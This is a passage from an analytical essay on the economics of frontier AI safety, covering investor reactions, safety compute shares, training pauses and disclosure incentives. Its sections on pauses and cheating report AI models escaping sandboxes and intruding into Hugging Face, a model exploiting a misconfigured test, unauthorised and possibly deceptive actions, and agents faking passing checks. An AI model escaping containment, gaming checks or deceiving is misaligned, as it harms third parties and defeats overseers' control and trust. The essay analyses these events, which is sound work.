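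Investors respond more visibly to news about capability. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the returns of companies whose shares tend to rise with AI stocks with those of companies whose shares do not, from five days before to ten days after major model releases. The first group outperforms by more around releases, although much of its advantage builds up at other times. A developer that delays a model for safety can therefore expect investors to notice the delay, but they may not notice if the extra testing prevents an accident.

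Event studies cannot directly measure how the Hugging Face incident affected OpenAI's value, because OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Anthropic's shares have traded for less than three weeks. Google's parent company is listed, but a moderate loss in its AI business could be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price.

### What buyers say they would pay

Experiments can separate safety from price and capability because the researcher decides how the products differ. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) did this for privacy. Each of 1,999 American users of AI assistants made six choices in June 2026, each time picking one of two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions differed at random in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained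 advertising.

Zou estimates the dollar value of each feature by dividing its effect on people's choices by the effect of adding one dollar to the monthly price. A promise that nobody would read the conversations raised the chance of choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and an extra dollar lowered it by about one point, so the promise was worth about $11 a month.

| Promise | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
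| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No advertising in answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Participants wanted protection, and wanted more of it when they had more to lose, but they were not spending real money. Over 80% of users said they were concerned about their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%. All three promises benefit the person who pays for them, so the experiment measures demand for the kind of safety that markets already reward best.

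Trust did not determine which assistant people used most. Among survey respondents who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. The survey can't establish whether using Claude leads people to trust it or the reverse. It also took place a month before the Hugging Face incident.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found stronger demand in an experiment where people could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised AI service tended to overbid. This suggests that buyers will pay for safety when they can be certain of getting it. No existing test of a frontier model offers that certainty.

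*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of how people want to use AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. If trust works this way, every supplier will lose some customers after an accident that damages trust in AI generally, but a supplier with a good record won't be able to charge much more than its rivals.

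The same survey gives a reason not to take the dollar values literally. The median payment for help at work, the kind of service people valued most, was $8.99 a month, which is less than the value Zou's users put on a single privacy promise.

Business buyers are in a better position to punish a supplier. Okta (2026), which sells software for managing employees' logins, says large organisations use AI products from several companies to keep their options open. A business with two contracts can quickly move work from one supplier to the other. But a second supplier also makes an accident at the first less alarming. In addition, records of which products a business uses do not show whether safety influenced the choice.

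### Business spending after the Hugging Face incident

Payments are better evidence than stated intentions. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that 35.8% of the businesses in its data paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3% paid Anthropic. By April 2026, Anthropic had taken the lead, 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

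The change is weak evidence that customers reward safety, even though Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company. It came about three months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also lost only 3.5 percentage points while Anthropic gained 20, so most of Anthropic's new customers probably added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. The figures don't separate Anthropic's reputation for caution from the quality of its models, such as their strength at coding. Among the consumers in Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall.

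Soon after the incident, on 24 August, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Ramp's latest data showed a shift back towards OpenAI. Ramp's May release had covered April, so the August release probably covered July and included little more than a week after the news broke. This makes the data better evidence against a sudden loss of customers than against a gradual one.

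Price changes make the following months hard to interpret. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) calculates that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had just announced price cuts. A customer that buys the same number of tokens after such a drop spends 41% less, even if its trust in the supplier has not changed. Ramp also points out that many engineers take holidays in August.

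Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that business spending on AI reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September's. The incident evidently did not cause a lasting retreat from AI as a whole, although spending might have grown faster without it. A month after the incident, Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, described some businesses turning to Chinese open-source models. Users can sometimes remove the safeguards from such models, so fear of dangerous AI is unlikely to have driven this shift.

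The incident may even have made OpenAI's models more appealing to some buyers, because it showed that the models could find a previously unknown way into another company's systems. A buyer who wants an agent for difficult technical work could have been both alarmed and impressed. A researcher could separate these reactions by offering business buyers pairs of models with the same price and test scores but different accident records, much as Zou did with privacy. Monthly spending totals cannot separate them, because prices, models and news all change together.

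### From common accidents to rare ones

The accidents in these studies happened often enough for researchers to count them, and the companies usually survived. An event study needs a share price after the accident, so it cannot measure the reaction to a disaster that closes the stock market. Repeated accidents also help customers and investors learn which companies are less safe, since an airline that neglects maintenance for decades will probably accumulate a worse record than its rivals.

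A clean record is much weaker evidence of carefulness when accidents are rare. Suppose a careless AI developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the careful one. If an investor initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either type, five years without a catastrophe should raise the investor's estimate of the probability that it is careful only from 50% to 51%.

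Smaller accidents could be more informative if investors treat them as warnings. Suppose an incident convinces investors that a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it, rather than 0.1%. If they discount steady future profits at 5% a year, the company's value should fall by about 1.9%, or $19 billion. A researcher studying a single incident could not distinguish that fall from ordinary price movements. If the catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, the same increase in probability would add $100 billion a year to society's expected losses.

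## What firms spend and what they do when safety costs time

Where customers, investors and courts give developers only weak reasons to be careful, safety spending depends heavily on the developers' own judgement. Their accounts contain little information about this spending. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. The available figures on safety come mostly from the developers' own announcements and measure different things.

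### Shares of computing power

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, described earlier, at least 73% of the company's computing budget goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73%, safety research would get a little over 4% of the whole budget.

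The 6% may understate how much effort goes into safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public. That can be consistent with the 6% because some safety research needs little computing power. If safety researchers each used a quarter as much computing power as other researchers, a company with 20% of its researchers on safety would use about 6% of its research computing for safety.

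In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down. It doesn't give a direction for each number, but it evidently regards the way it now divides its chips as partly a product of the race. One would expect this view from a firm that sees a gap between what is best for itself and what is best for the industry.

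OpenAI's best-known recent figure is larger but covers only part of its computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the 20% is a share of the monitored inference, the computing used to run models rather than to adjust them. The cost also varies a lot between tasks. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total research computing if monitored inference made up a tenth of it, and 10% if it made up half.

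In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

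Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its chips would have shrunk, because the promise was for 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023. If that computing power grew tenfold, the same chips would make up 2% of the total. OpenAI also published no ongoing figures for what the team received, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only when people left.

### Staff and publications

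Staff counts are even rougher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That implies a few hundred people at most, since a large airliner seats roughly 300 to 400. Olson called the investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with spending on making models more powerful.

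Some employees without safety job titles also care about the problem. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, reports that by September, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed a public statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Signing a statement takes much less commitment than changing jobs, but it suggests that many people outside safety teams might support a larger safety budget. The events at OpenAI in 2023 showed how much leverage employees can have.

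*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure labs' priorities from what they publish. The study used a language model to sort 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other topics by their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for caution.

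This does not show that Anthropic's safety spending fell. The study did not count the separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety work. The company has also posted more product news on its main site as its business has grown. The study gives every blog post the same weight, whether it reports a week of work or a year of it.

The larger problem is that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger. A developer with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish eight of each, so half of its publications would be about safety. If it became more secretive and published only two of the capability projects, the safety share would rise to 80%, even though nobody had changed what they work on. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. It publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes its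 safety share look small.

### What counts as safety work

How a developer defines safety work, a question raised in the first section, can considerably change its reported safety budget. Suppose that, of every 100 chips in a research programme, 4 do work that helps only safety and 10 do work that helps both safety and capability, such as training with human feedback. The safety share is 14% if the developer counts those 10 chips and 4% if it doesn't.

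Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would use the stricter definition, counting any work that improves capability as capability work even if it also helps safety. They propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing power. Their purpose is to slow AI development, so they care most about stopping developers from relabelling capability research. A developer that wants to look careful has an incentive to count work that serves both purposes as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the strict side, because they consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect measure.

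Safety work also happens outside research. The filters that screen customers' requests for misuse run on chips that serve customers, and Dean and Larsen list them separately from research. Anthropic's 6% covers research and development, so it probably excludes most of this screening. A product team that trains a coding agent not to delete files may record all of its work as product development. A developer that builds safety into every team could therefore report a smaller safety budget than one that keeps it in a separate department, even if the first does more safety work.

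Park notes that outsiders would need Anthropic's definitions and a chance to repeat the sorting on a random sample of jobs to check the company's figure. They would also need more than one week of data, because a single large training run or a batch of safety tests before a release could shift the share considerably.

We therefore can't use these figures to determine whether Anthropic spends more on safety than OpenAI, let alone whether either spends enough. They do make it hard to believe that safety research takes close to half of a frontier developer's research computing. The benefit of additional spending is less clear, since extra chips speed up safety research only modestly in Gan's model.

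### OpenAI's training pauses

Delays are easier to observe than budgets, because a developer usually has to explain why a model is late. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Park describes a group of agents that reached the company's production infrastructure, the systems that serve its users.

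Anthropic had trouble with such tests too. Liu reports that it disclosed three intrusions from its own models' safety tests in the same month. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation, some of them possibly deceptive.

Then OpenAI received strong results from internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach, in which Astra was not involved, and Astra's results as the two developments that prompted the company's response.

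On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for desired outcomes. During the two-week pause, staff strengthened the research systems and tried to break into them. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

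The new monitoring system is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and the pause would affect later ones, so the pause probably cost little in immediate sales. The cost of holding back the largest run is harder to estimate because OpenAI set no end date.

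The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Liu cites press reports that its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams may take the most risk. Here, though, OpenAI slowed down despite its weaker sales, while Anthropic said it did not need to.

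OpenAI's two-week pause counts against the crudest version of the race argument, in which a developer that is behind never stops. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had selfish reasons for it, since a second break-in at another company would have brought lawsuits and angrier regulators. Some commenters whom Liu quotes also suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for disappointing training runs. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason for a pause.

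#### Did OpenAI underestimate the risk?

If monitoring was worth a 20% overhead in August, it may already have been worth that in June. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring costs a developer $500 million a year and prevents three-quarters of incidents that would each cost it $2 billion. Monitoring pays for itself if the chance of an incident is above one in three each year. A developer that puts the chance at 10% will skip monitoring, then buy it if an incident raises its estimate to 50%.

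Customers, rivals and the law changed little between June and August, but OpenAI learned a lot about what its models could do. This suggests that the earlier lack of monitoring came at least partly from OpenAI's beliefs about risk, not just its incentives. OpenAI also had some warning from its own safety report on the o1 model, published in September 2024. The report described a hacking test in which the model's target was broken and the model got the answer by exploiting a misconfigured part of the test system. That model didn't attack anyone outside OpenAI, so the warning was much milder than the later event.

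A mistaken belief can be reasonable, in which case better management would not have prevented it. The incentives may also have changed more than they seem to have, because a second breach would look like negligence and the first did not. Still, firm error is a more natural explanation here than in most of this section's cases, because a single incident led the company to adopt a safeguard that no law required and no customer paid for.

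On 20 September, after the first round of repairs, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. The company already had strong reasons to prevent another escape and had recently spent two weeks on the problem. The second escape therefore seems to reflect the limits of what it knew how to do more than indifference, although a longer first pause might have revealed the gap.

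### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its delay

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development of stronger models whenever it could not put in place the safeguards the policy required for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

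Keeping the old promise could have lost Anthropic its position at the frontier, because the company would have had to pause until its safeguards were ready, however long that took. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors pressed ahead. Kaplan was reasoning like a firm in a race model, and he gave a fairly clear description of a market failure. He did not argue that the safeguards had become unnecessary. The revision also shows that the original promise did little to bind the company. In race models, rivals have a reason to slow down only if they expect a commitment to last.

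Anthropic has nevertheless delayed models without being obliged to. In October, Amodei said that it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety and had turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

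He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. If the next model raised that rate by a fifth, a six-week delay would postpone roughly $1.5 billion of revenue, less than 2% of what the company had raised on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave after missing a revenue target, which is the test Sharma proposed.

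Anthropic may have lost even less ground to its main rival. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley argues that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn. He adds that Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow it more than the pause does. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

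#### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay. Its researchers can keep improving their training methods and testing them on smaller models, so the run that starts in January will probably use better methods than a November run would have.

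The same essay announced an experiment that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's forecasts for both versions of the rule assume that developers keep it in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

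| Waiting period | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A short wait after every new AI model adds up, because each model would otherwise help to build the next one sooner. Delaying a single training run leaves most of that cycle unaffected. These estimates come from a quantitative model with wide uncertainty, and the people who built it favour a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. But the difference between six weeks and three days is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

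The forecast covers only one possible benefit of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it does not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. Its value depends on what the security and alignment staff achieve by January, which the length of the delay does not reliably indicate.

Amodei (2026) also offers a commercial reason for such choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. If this is right, better recruitment helps offset what Anthropic gives up by being cautious, and some of what looks like sacrifice is close to what best serves the company's own interests. Rivals would also have more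 reason to copy visible practices, such as announced delays, than invisible ones. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in its being believed.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability rather than time for safety. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the model's weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

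The removal roughly doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model keeps 48 of the 57.5 percentage points by which it would have improved on its predecessor, or 83% of the gain. A criminal who downloads it still gets a far better hacking tool than Moonshot offered before. How much harm the removal prevents depends on whether the additional tasks the model fails include the hardest and most damaging attacks, which can't be determined from a single score.

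A developer that publishes its weights has a special reason to work on the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers and block a dangerous request, but Moonshot loses control of a model once people have downloaded it. Users can often strip out a trained habit of refusing, whereas they would have to teach the model material that it never saw. The sacrifice also cost Moonshot little in the wider market. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with public weights on an independent index of overall capability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

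The buyers most likely to mind are security professionals, who use the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Moonshot therefore made its product somewhat less useful to paying customers to protect outsiders, a choice that the pollution studies suggest markets reward least. The case shows that profit-seeking firms sometimes do this when they have to give up little. But the removal was partial, so the case is equally consistent with a firm that stops when it would have to give up more.

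### Why some agents cheat far more than others

Case histories differ too much to make comparing developers easy. A public tracker that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 is closer to a common test. It measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios, for example by making their work appear to pass a check instead of doing what the user asked. The table gives results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a report on them by the Chinese outlet East Money.

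| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences at the top deserve little weight. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so one scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between 8% and 51% deserves more weight because a model needs to cheat in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios to reach 51%.

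All four developers compete to sell agents in overlapping markets, so competitive pressure alone cannot explain such different results. Cheating also hurts the paying customer, so market pressure should discourage it. If an honest run saves a business $100 of an engineer's time, a cheating run costs it $150 to repair, and every run costs $5, then an agent that cheats 1% of the time is worth $92.50 a run on average. One that cheats 50% of the time loses the business $30 a run, and the business would be better off without an agent if the cheating rate were above 38%.

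On those numbers, a developer whose agent cheats half the time seems to be wasting money, which would be the firm's own mistake. But testers often choose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. If the same agent cheated in only 5% of ordinary work, it would still be worth $82.50 a run, and many buyers might not notice the difference. Its developer could then reasonably spend its money on something else.

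Google's two results are the most useful part of the comparison because both models come from a company with one set of owners. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so Google evidently knows how to build a model that rarely cheats. Flash is Google's line of cheaper, faster models, which customers often use for short, repetitive jobs, such as sorting messages, that offer little opportunity to cheat. Much of the gap could be explained by these differences in customers, by progress between generations, or by methods that work less well on cheaper models.

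There is no such internal comparison for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It may lack the skill to train cheating out of its models, its customers may not ask it to, or it may underestimate what cheating costs it. Its response to the ranking would help distinguish these explanations. If it cut the cheating rate quickly and cheaply, it had probably overlooked a profitable improvement. If it spent heavily and the rate stayed high, lack of skill would be the better explanation. If it did nothing and kept its customers, cheating probably wasn't costing it much.

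OpenAI's model cheated least, yet the company had two serious containment failures within about three months, so no single measure can summarize how careful a company is. Making a model work honestly for users and testing its dangerous skills securely require different staff and precautions, and customers directly benefit from only the first. We should therefore expect this combination from a company that responds to its customers. It could also mean that OpenAI learned from the summer's failures before it trained the model.

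### The pauses nobody hears about

All of these delays became public because a company announced them or had to explain itself after an accident. Two developers might each face 40 choices a year between keeping a deadline and running another safety test. If one ran the test 30 times and the other 4 times, but each publicised only its three most impressive delays, outsiders would see the same record of caution from both.

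The missing cases could make developers look either more or less careful than they are. A developer has good reason to keep quiet about a test it skipped. But it may also hide a delay that would alarm investors or reveal its plans to rivals, and it can cancel a dangerous project before outsiders hear of it. Even with a complete list of delays, outsiders could not judge how long each one should have been, because they still would not know how much risk it removed.

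Case reports also make motives hard to separate. A delay for safety may coincide with a shortage of chips, a disappointing model or a rival's slowdown, and an executive can truthfully mention only the most flattering reason. Jacob Young, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that a fake pause would be risky for Anthropic because an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but much less against a selective account. Records of computing use would provide a better check. With the kind of logs that Dean and Larsen want developers to keep, an auditor could see whether Anthropic's chips moved from pretraining to security tests and alignment research in November, or just to the next stage of training.

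## What firms disclose and why they stay silent

A developer that publicises only its most impressive delays is relying on outsiders not to assume the worst about the rest. In theory, this should fail. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, every seller with something good to report will disclose it, and only the worst seller will stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

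### How unravelling works

Suppose four sellers offer products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Buyers can't see the quality, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth. A seller can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If all four say nothing, buyers pay the average of 2.5. The seller of quality 4 can get 4 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and they pay 2. That price is too low for the seller of quality 3, so it discloses. The price of a silent product falls to 1.5, so the seller of quality 2 discloses too, and buyers can infer that the last silent product has quality 1.

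If frontier AI worked like this, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. A developer with reassuring test results would publish them, and everyone could assume that a missing result was bad.

### Why sellers stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually costs something, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this cost can stop the unravelling partway. If proof costs 0.6 in the example, the sellers of quality 4 and 3 still disclose. The seller of quality 2 stays silent because it would keep only 1.4 after paying for proof, while products without proof sell for 1.5. If proof costs 1.2, only the best seller discloses. An AI developer's main loss from disclosure is often the advantage it gives rivals. A detailed account of how a model reached a test score might save a competitor months of work. Careful developers face this loss as well as careless ones, so silence is weaker evidence of a problem.

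Buyers may also doubt whether a seller knows the quality of its own product, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and only half of all sellers have tested their products. Sellers that know they have quality 3 or 4 disclose it, and everybody else is silent. Two-thirds of the silent sellers don't know their quality, so buyers pay about 2.17 for a silent product. A seller that knows it has quality 1 can therefore stay silent and collect more than twice what its product is worth. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes no result for a dangerous skill, outsiders can't tell whether it found something alarming or never ran the test.

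Unravelling fails completely if buyers can't check sellers' claims. If any seller can claim high quality without proof, all of them will, and buyers will ignore the claims. Buyers often can't check a developer's assurance that its internal safeguards are strong.

A disclosed problem may also become evidence in a lawsuit or give legislators a reason to act. Even a confidential report to one government office, which takes little staff time, can lead to new safety rules or to officials taking more control of a project. An outside inspector may later disagree with the company in public. These risks are greatest for the developer with the worst news, so it is more willing to stay silent and accept customers' suspicion.

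A developer that stays silent about catastrophic risk may lose little or no business, even if everyone correctly infers that it is hiding a danger. Unravelling depends on buyers paying less when a developer doesn't disclose, and the pollution studies suggest that customers rarely do so when the danger falls on other people.

### Buyers who trust silence too much

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested in a laboratory experiment whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or said nothing. Senders couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. Under full unravelling, receivers who saw no number would always guess 1.

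Senders showed their high numbers but often withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Senders' stated beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect to benefit from staying silent. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

Buyers of AI rarely get such feedback. A developer that withholds a worrying test result may never have to reveal it, and an accident may not happen for years. But a bank that buys AI for thousands of employees has lawyers and security staff who can ask awkward questions, which the receivers in the laboratory could not do.

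### Two transparency indices

The best-known measure of what AI developers disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project based at Stanford University. It awards companies up to 100 points for publishing specific information about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

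Part of the 18-point fall in the average score comes from changes in the companies and criteria the researchers used. They added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. With 13 companies in the index, the other nine must have averaged about 48, so the newcomers account for roughly 8 of the 18 points. The researchers also made the criteria stricter, and nobody can say exactly how much that lowered the scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. Stricter criteria alone probably don't explain that drop, since IBM scored 95 under the same criteria.

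The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This resembles an unravelling that stops partway, where a developer discloses enough to avoid looking like the worst and keeps the rest secret. IBM, which mostly sells to businesses and doesn't compete at the frontier, probably has fewer secrets worth keeping.

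A company could earn points by fully describing a dangerous model, so a high score is not evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

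| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | no |

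The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, as the theory of unravelling would predict. But the institute also counts taking part in the survey as one of its indicators, and experts may give a company a lower grade when they have less information about it. So we can't tell from the index whether a company does nothing about safety or does something without disclosing it.

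The grades also look more precise than they are. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the grades reward agreement with the institute's policy views as well as careful conduct.

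Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and the other two leading companies got a B-, but none of the three got above a D+ for existential safety. By this measure, the frontier developers are weaker at addressing the gravest risks than at telling people about them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In principle, a company can support its claims without revealing useful secrets to rivals by showing its evidence to a trustworthy independent evaluator, who then tells everyone else whether the evidence supports those claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has done such reviews several times for Anthropic.

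In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had concluded that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the release of the model in question, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

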